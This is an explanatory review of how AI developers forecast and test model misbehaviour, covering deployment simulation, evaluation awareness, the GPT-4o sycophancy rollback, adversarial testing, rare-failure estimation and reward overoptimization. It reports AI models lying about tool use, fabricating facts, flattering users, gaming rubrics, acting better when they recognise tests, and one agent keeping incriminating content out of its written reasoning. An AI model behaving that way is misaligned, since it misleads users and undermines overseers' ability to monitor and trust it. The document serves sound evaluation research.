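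The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, although part of the work took place after the release. All the forecasts for the older models were retrospective.

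### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The Challenging Prompts covered nine content categories, which gives 27 changes over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the Challenging Prompts. Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of large changes.

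The simulation's advantage over the Challenging Prompts was less general than these percentages suggest. Three of the prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where no model gave any unsafe replies to them, so they could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the other ten cases and the prompts in seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the prompts nine times. The extremism result does show that a fixed set of hard cases can stop producing failures while real users still encounter them.

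The forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the realized rates, with a median error of 1.5-fold. Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, and reflecting those differences is enough to produce much of it. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change.

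The table shows some of the successes and failures for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Realized rate | Simulation | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

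Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates overall, and it did not. They scored each forecast p against K flagged replies out of N by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Three categories largely determined the average. The simulation's big advantage on lying about tools was about the same size as its disadvantage on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking then tipped the balance against it.

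The researchers offer two reasons. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat, and the simulation had some error even when nothing changed. The simulation was closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. A developer cares most about the large changes but cannot know before release which categories they will be in, and so cannot tell which forecast to use for each.

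The simulation had a better average score than the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047) and was closer in six of the nine categories they shared. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as a confirmed prediction, because they corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes. Before the corrections, the p-value for this comparison was 0.006. One correction improved the estimates from the Challenging Prompts. The other changed the previous model's rate of fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much better.

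The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change in the rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The researchers acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

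Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the method can discover new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated traffic would have found it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in real traffic. The researchers calculated that a behaviour with a rate of about 0.003% would appear around 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They could therefore rule out new misbehaviour above that rate, assuming that the auditor notices anything that appears at least ten times. Calculator hacking gives only limited support for that assumption, because it is a single, fairly common behaviour found in retrospect.

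### Where the error came from

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. The ratio of forecast to realized rate then splits into two factors:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

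The first bracket measures the effect of a change in traffic, because the model and the simulation are the same and only the source of the prefixes differs. This is covariate shift if x is the prefix. The second bracket measures errors in the simulated environment, because it compares simulated with real behaviour on GPT-5.4's own traffic. The two factors partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

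The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect simulation, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, not 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch, since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software that served real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a later version of the method. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for other misbehaviour. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened, and a forecast loses much of its advantage over an ordinary test score if nobody checks it.

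The environment is harder to reproduce for agents that use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read or change files, and a developer cannot safely let an untested model repeat them on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated session as real 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

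OpenAI has used this version to compare coding agents before release. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of staff use showed increases of similar size. For GPT-6 Astra, the simulation produced 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from OpenAI's own engineers, so the company treats the results more as evidence about internal use than about public use.

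### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, which would make its measured failure rate too low. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. Testing on real conversations reduces the problem because they do not look like tests.

Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from deployment simulation. The traditional tests included mathematics problems, coding tasks and tests of deception. The model relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py.

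Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, so the researchers also examined GPT-5.2's written reasoning while it worked. In 0.12% of real conversations, the model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it, compared with 0.84% to 76% of runs in the different groups of traditional tests. It explicitly considered that someone might be testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the alignment tests. In simulated deployment, every measure of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use.

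Results for coding agents are less reassuring. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original sessions, which came from several models. After excluding every task in which either Astra or Sol showed this awareness, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. This check covers only awareness that a model writes down. The same system card reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there, so the exclusion may have missed some cases.

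### Whether outsiders can use older public conversations

User conversations are private, so outside auditors usually cannot run this kind of test on recent traffic. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their anonymized chats. The researchers used each of three GPT-5-series models to generate new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Their predictions of real misbehavior rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent traffic. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

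These are fairly good results for conversations two or three years old. One likely reason is that a change in the mix of inputs matters little when a failure is about equally likely on most of them. The public data can also reveal a fault specific to a new model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use.

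WildChat did much worse on the kinds of use that have changed most. Sheahan and Carroll tested five models and singled out six categories related to tool use and longer tasks, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished something. WildChat's errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user turns, and 3% were just a greeting, so such data contain few situations in which an agent might misreport a long piece of work.

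Outside auditors also lack access to a model's private reasoning, which many graders use to judge its intent. When Williams and colleagues repeated the WildChat test without that reasoning, the average error in the relevant categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If an auditor only wants to rank models, the choice of distribution may matter less. Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5.4 to judge replies by models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They compared the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. This may be because ordinary traffic reveals the same underlying tendencies as a stress test. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously,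 that common failures, such as invented facts and poor judgement about when to refuse, also dominate Petri's overall scores. In that case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

### How a sample of past traffic can mislead

A developer needs the weights p(x) for the coming months but has only past traffic from which to estimate them. New tools, news events, school terms and changes in privacy settings can all alter what people ask. A more capable model can also change its own traffic, because users give it tasks they would not have given its predecessor. Old conversations contain few of these tasks, and reweighting cannot supply the missing ones. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method would withstand a sudden change in what models can do.

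Drift in the data was modest. The prefix error of at most about 2.5-fold for GPT-5.4 suggests that one release's traffic is a reasonable guide to the next. Yet for the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than between consecutive models. Updates to OpenAI's instructions to its models may account for some of this variation. If changes in traffic cause much of the rest, developers should sample from the most recent weeks, although a longer period would cover more seasons and kinds of use.

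Frequency alone is also an incomplete guide to expected harm. A failure that occurs in one conversation in ten million contributes as much expected harm as a failure that occurs in one in a thousand, if the rarer failure does 10,000 times as much damage. A random sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing the rarer failure. Williams and colleagues and OpenAI therefore recommend using deployment simulation alongside adversarial tests, which can target such failures directly.

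Some causes of a model's behaviour in deployment lie outside the conversations. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical services that use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model by itself cannot distinguish the two services, however representative its questions are. Deployment simulation addresses part of this problem by running the candidate model in an environment similar to the real product.

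Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined what 16 benchmarks measure. None scored whether a reply helps the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions or how certain it is. WildBench takes its questions from a collection of over a million real chats, but it too leaves out this part of what users need from an answer.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A developer can test a model with real users and still release a flawed one if it measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward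 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Most of OpenAI's own evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, and began to withdraw it the following Monday.

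The inputs in the A/B test are hard to fault. Real users brought their own questions to the candidate model, so the test was closer to deployment than any simulation based on old conversations. But it measured ratings, preferences between replies, and patterns of use, and people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, even when it is bad for them. In terms of the average A(p), the weights p(x) were roughly right, but the test recorded approval instead of whether the reply served the user well. A larger test of the same kind would have measured approval more precisely without fixing this problem.

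The choice of cases may still have contributed. OpenAI concedes that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch the behaviour. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Few users in a short test have come to depend on the model's encouragement. But a longer test that counted only approval might have had the same result, since those users might be the most enthusiastic. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same limitation.

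The expert testers provide the best evidence that measurement was the main fault. They were not a representative sample of users, yet some noticed a problem that the A/B test did not show, because they judged the model's behaviour by a different standard. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B test results are good.

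Deployment simulation replaces users' approval with graders that check for specific faults, so a flattering reply does not score well just because users like it. The method still requires choosing the right faults and building accurate graders. Comparing forecasts with real traffic cannot confirm either, because the same graders label the simulated and the real traffic. If a grader missed half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast could still appear accurate. The 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked in 2026 included encouragement of emotional dependence and reinforcement of delusional beliefs, but not sycophancy in general. Whether the simulation would have caught the GPT-4o update therefore depends on how much of its flattery fell into those two categories, and on whether the automated auditor would have flagged the rest as a fault.

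## The case for testing on inputs chosen to cause failure

Some failures are too rare to show up reliably in a sample of real conversations but too harmful to allow even once, such as a model helping a user make a biological weapon. The argument for adversarial testing is that developers have to search for these failures instead of waiting for them to occur.

### How little a clean sample rules out

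Suppose a failure occurs in one conversation in 10 million. The probability that a random sample of 1 million conversations contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

A developer would therefore miss the failure about nine times in ten. If the model then has a billion conversations with users, the expected number of failures is 100.

A sample with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is r, the probability of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. After 1 million conversations with no failures, the limit is three per million, or up to 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. Lowering the limit to one in 10 million takes 30 million conversations with no failures. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in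 10,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms in a sample of that size, and someone would have to check them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Choosing the inputs greatly reduces the number of queries needed to find a rare failure. If testers can write prompts that produce the failure one time in 100, about 300 prompts give them a 95% chance of seeing it.

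The arithmetic also assumes that the rate stays the same after release. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that inputs that are very rare in training can become much more common in use, especially if someone chooses them deliberately. A prompt that appeared in one in 10 million conversations last month may spread quickly once a user discovers what it does.

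### Christiano's argument for worst-case guarantees

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the right target for some failures is zero, rather than a low rate. In *Learning with catastrophes*, he defines a catastrophe as an event that we are "not willing to let … happen even a single time". His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

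Christiano starts from the premise that a powerful system might do irreversible damage quickly. Good average performance on the training distribution is then not enough, because the system may still fail on a new distribution, or with small probability on the old one. Developers need some assurance that it never fails too badly, which is a weaker demand than good performance on every input. He is mainly concerned with what he calls malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to something harmful, rather than with ordinary incompetence.

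One approach is to train an adversary to search for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and then to train the model on whatever the adversary finds. The hope is that if the adversary finds no such inputs, none exist. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested this approach on a text-generation task in which the output had to avoid describing injuries.

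Christiano acknowledges a weakness in that hope. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. The 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years, but a million deployed copies of the model would accumulate 34 years of running time in about 18 minutes. The world is also more complex than any test, so it will produce failures that the adversary did not. He therefore considers two other techniques alongside adversarial search. Verification means trying to prove that no input leads to a catastrophe, which requires a formal definition of catastrophe. Transparency means examining the model's internal computations. In a model trained by gradient descent, any part capable enough to do deliberate harm must also have been active on the training data, so researchers may be able to find it there without the input that would trigger the harm.

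*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives another reason to distrust average performance. A model might learn to appear aligned so that training leaves it unchanged, and it would then pass any number of tests that it recognized as tests.

The argument shows why one would want a guarantee, but adversarial testing cannot provide one. One catastrophic output proves that the model is not safe on all inputs, but a search that finds none is evidence only about the inputs it would have reached. How reassuring this is depends on how well the same testers find failures that are known to exist.

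### What a score on hard cases cannot show

Because the testers choose the cases, an adversarial score does not estimate how often the model fails in real use, and more skilful testers can raise the score without any change in the model. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others because it covers the wrong kinds of input.

Selection also biases comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 1% of the same 10,000 prompts, and 30 of each model's 100 failures are shared. If a developer builds a test from the old model's failures, the old model will fail on all of it and the new one on 30%. The new model will look much better even though both fail equally often on the full set, because the 30% measures only how far their failures overlap. A test built from the new model's failures would make the old model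 look better by the same margin.

A model can appear to improve without changing if it is retested on prompts it failed. Suppose it gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, whatever the prompt. The developer runs it once on 10,000 prompts, keeps the 100 or so that it got wrong, and runs it on them again. It will now fail on about one. If the developer had changed the model between the two runs, the change would appear to have removed 99% of the failures, even if it had no effect. The developer therefore needs to rerun the old model on the selected prompts too, so that both scores come from fresh answers.

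Pooling the failures of both models removes the bias between them. In the example, the pool contains 170 prompts, and each model fails on 100 of them, or 59%. But a third model whose failures were not added to the pool would again have an unfair advantage.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of easy questions from the pooled failures of five models. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question as a seed only if at least one of the five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then expanded seeds into families of four closely related questions. The finished benchmark has 136 families, or 544 questions.

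Of the 18 models the researchers tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure is the share of families in which a model gets all four questions right on each of four tries. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They were able to answer the questions, since they solved every family when one success in four tries was enough.

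The stricter figure indicates how the errors are distributed. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 answers in a family right 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in certain families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

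The single-try scores are high, even though the test was built from failures, because the selection rule was lenient. Five models tried each question four times, which gave 20 chances for an error. If every model had a 3% chance of error on each try, a question would still have a 46% chance of being selected.

The rule probably also widened the gap between the two measures, because it favours questions that models usually but not always get right, and a set of easy questions chosen without regard to failure would have fewer of these. The researchers also selected questions for "Shock Value", meaning that a wrong answer would look absurd, so 14% is not an estimate of how often people will meet such lapses. The five models used for selection came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the benchmark may understate faults specific to other companies' models.

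The benchmark will also become easier as developers fix the failures it exposes. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google is keeping 432 of the 544 questions private and running a public competition, open until December 15, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

### Oversampling risky cases and correcting the weights

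A developer can estimate a real-world failure rate from hard cases by recording how heavily the test oversampled them. Suppose an automatic screen flags 0.1% of conversations as risky. The developer grades 10,000 flagged conversations and finds 50 failures, a rate of 0.5%. Flagged conversations therefore contribute 0.001 × 0.005, or five failures per million conversations overall. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would probably have contained no failures.

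The failure rate in the unflagged traffic is harder to bound. If the developer also grades 10,000 unflagged conversations and finds no failures, the upper limit for that group is 3/10,000, or 300 per million. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from about 5 to 305 per million, and grading more flagged conversations would hardly narrow the range. The method works well only if there is separate evidence that the screen misses very little.

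Wu and Hilton tested a more refined version, importance sampling. It draws inputs from a distribution q that favours the rare event, and corrects for this by weighting each input by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution:

P(event) = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1(event occurs on x)].

They used three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of tokens (words or parts of words) drawn independently from lists such as English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model choosing a particular target token as its top prediction for the next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to be useful.

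They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which does not need to find any input that causes the event. The better of its two versions splits the activations just before the model's output into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every run. This turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the target.

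Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q̂ of a true probability p with the loss p/q̂ − ln(p/q̂) − 1. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low, so it penalizes underestimates, which are falsely reassuring, more heavily. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the better importance sampling method, 2.16 for the better extrapolation method and 2.62 for the best constant guess. Their squared errors on a logarithmic scale correspond to typical errors of about 5-fold, 9-fold and 14-fold, respectively.

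In practice, a developer's estimates would probably have even larger errors. Before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton rescaled its estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets, and a developer worried about a failure that has never occurred would have no such data. Real conversations are also harder than independent tokens because nobody can write down p(x) for them. The failures that matter also usually involve long outputs or a series of actions.

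Importance sampling is also limited because it has to find examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that leads to a particular hash is practically impossible, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Extrapolation could in principle deal with such cases, but its accuracy stopped improving when the researchers gave it more samples. The likely source of bias, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), is that parts of an activation can be uncorrelated without being independent.

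Wu and Hilton hope that better estimators could detect a model that behaves well only in training. Developers would define a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe under it. This approach would combine broad coverage with a search for the worst case, but it would need far more accurate estimators than those they tested.

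### Extrapolating from the tail

Jones and colleagues estimate the risk of rare failures from queries that have not yet caused any. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability and measure it for a few hundred queries. They then look at how the highest values grow as they add queries, and extend the trend to the number of queries expected in deployment.

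The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, which describes the highest values in large samples, implies that for a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is roughly linear in ψ when ψ is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Under the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor.

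Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by two-thirds, from 13.8 to 9.2. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast for −log p is 6.1 at 10,000 queries, a probability of about one in 460, and 4.1 at 100,000 queries, or about one in 60.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger sets. For most tests they calculated the probability of one specific harmful output, or of a key word in it, because that takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular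 job, and measured how often the model then chose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, whereas the method fits a line to only the highest ones.

The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Baseline |
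|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query (misuse) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability (misuse, 1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (misuse, 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The tail method was clearly better than the baseline, and it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. But its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. If so, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally very wrong, and a developer can't tell which kind of forecast the method has produced.

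Results were better in a smaller test closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each query and checked them for the key word. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts concern a larger number of the same kind of query. A language model wrote the misuse queries to get harmful answers, so the results apply to a bigger adversarial test, not to ordinary use. To forecast failures in ordinary use, a developer would have to start from a sample of real traffic, as Jones and colleagues suggest. They did not study changes in the kinds of query, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They also did not check forecasts for deployments more than about 1,000 times larger than the test. A failure with an unusual trigger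 is a more basic problem. If the trigger has nothing in common with the ten worst queries in the test, the fitted line contains no information about it.

### Repairing a proxy before training

Developers can fix a failure without knowing how common it is. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses adversarial cases to repair scoring rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for answering a particular query. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the share met becomes the reward in training. If the query asks for the capital of France and the only criterion is that the answer names Paris, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia earns full marks.

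Their system, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before training. One language model writes an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric while containing a serious defect. If the verifier gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

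Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the query gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests, so the gain did not come simply from longer rubrics.

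Writing out an answer and giving it a deliberate defect both contributed to the gain. When the attacking model only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%. The rubric may not really miss a defect described this way, and revising the rubric to catch it can penalize good answers. When the model wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate defect, accuracy was 72.8%. The size of the gain also depended on which model wrote the rubrics. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with a weak model, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with a stronger one.

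The researchers then trained three small language models on 2,000 WildChat queries, using the repaired rubrics as rewards. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric methods. In the other two, it was slightly behind on raw win rates but ahead after correcting for length and style. Yang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking, since longer and more heavily formatted answers are a common way to exploit a rubric. They caution that a mistake by the judge can introduce a new fault into the rubric. The attacks are also only guesses at what a policy will learn to exploit, so some of the most important gaps may not appear until training begins.

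## The case for testing on what optimization produces

Developers who test a policy after training can see, rather than guess, which of the proxy's errors it exploits. Optimization makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they are good or overrated, and makes responses that the proxy wrongly marks down rarer. The argument for testing on the post-optimization distribution is that it contains the responses users will receive, so the proxy and the objective have to agree on them.

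### How a rare error becomes common

In the earlier best-of-n example, one response in 1,000 from the starting policy is an exploit, and the reward model scores exploits above all other responses. The chance that best-of-n returns an exploit rises from 0.1% at n = 1 to about 10% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000.

If the reward model orders ordinary responses perfectly, its accuracy on pairs from the starting policy is 99.8%, because only one pair in 500 contains an exploit. Among the responses that best-of-1,000 keeps, 46% of pairs consist of an exploit and an ordinary response, and the reward model gets all of these wrong.

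The fault is also much easier to find in the optimized policy. Someone who reads 100 responses from the starting policy has a 90% chance of seeing no exploits, but should see about 63 in 100 responses from best-of-1,000.

Exploits lower average quality late in optimization. Suppose the quality of ordinary responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an exploit has a quality of −5.

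| n | Chance of an exploit | Mean quality without exploits | Overall mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | −0.005 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3.24 | −1.97 |

Quality is higher at n = 100 than at n = 10, so a developer who tested only those two values would miss the collapse at n = 1,000. The test has to use as much optimization as the developer plans to apply.

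Best-of-n cannot make any response more than n times as common as it is under the starting policy. An exploit that the starting policy produces once in a billion responses therefore hardly matters at n = 1,000, and it will almost never appear in a test of the optimized policy. In a broad or adversarial test, evaluators may spend a lot of effort on such exploits. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, since it can keep raising the probability of a response that has scored well.

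### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this question. As they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, the proxy score kept rising, but the score from the gold reward model rose at first and then fell.

They describe the gold score with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and starting policies, and let R be the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. Then

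best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. A larger α means a faster initial rise, and a larger β means the proxy's errors offset the gains sooner. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β exp(α/β − 1).

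Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.6 and β is 0.15. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, or n of about 150. The gain is 0.6 at the peak and falls to zero at 16 nats. If a better reward model halves β, the peak moves to 16 nats and the gain there is 1.2. Reaching that peak would take about 24 million draws per prompt, so in practice a developer using best-of-n would never see the decline. Best-of-n on the same policy can therefore be safe with one reward model and harmful with another.

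Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure. They chose it because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried. It cannot hold close to the starting policy, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to reduce it. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak.

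### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. β fell smoothly as the number of parameters increased, while a single value of α fitted all the reinforcement learning runs. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, and reward models trained on fewer were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve it.

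A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Many developers add a penalty on KL divergence to the reward to try to prevent overoptimization. In these experiments, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

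The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts can be very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response that a small reward model scored highest out of ten was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. A few examples from an optimized policy can therefore give the wrong impression. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgement, and here it scored the pothole answer above the sponge.

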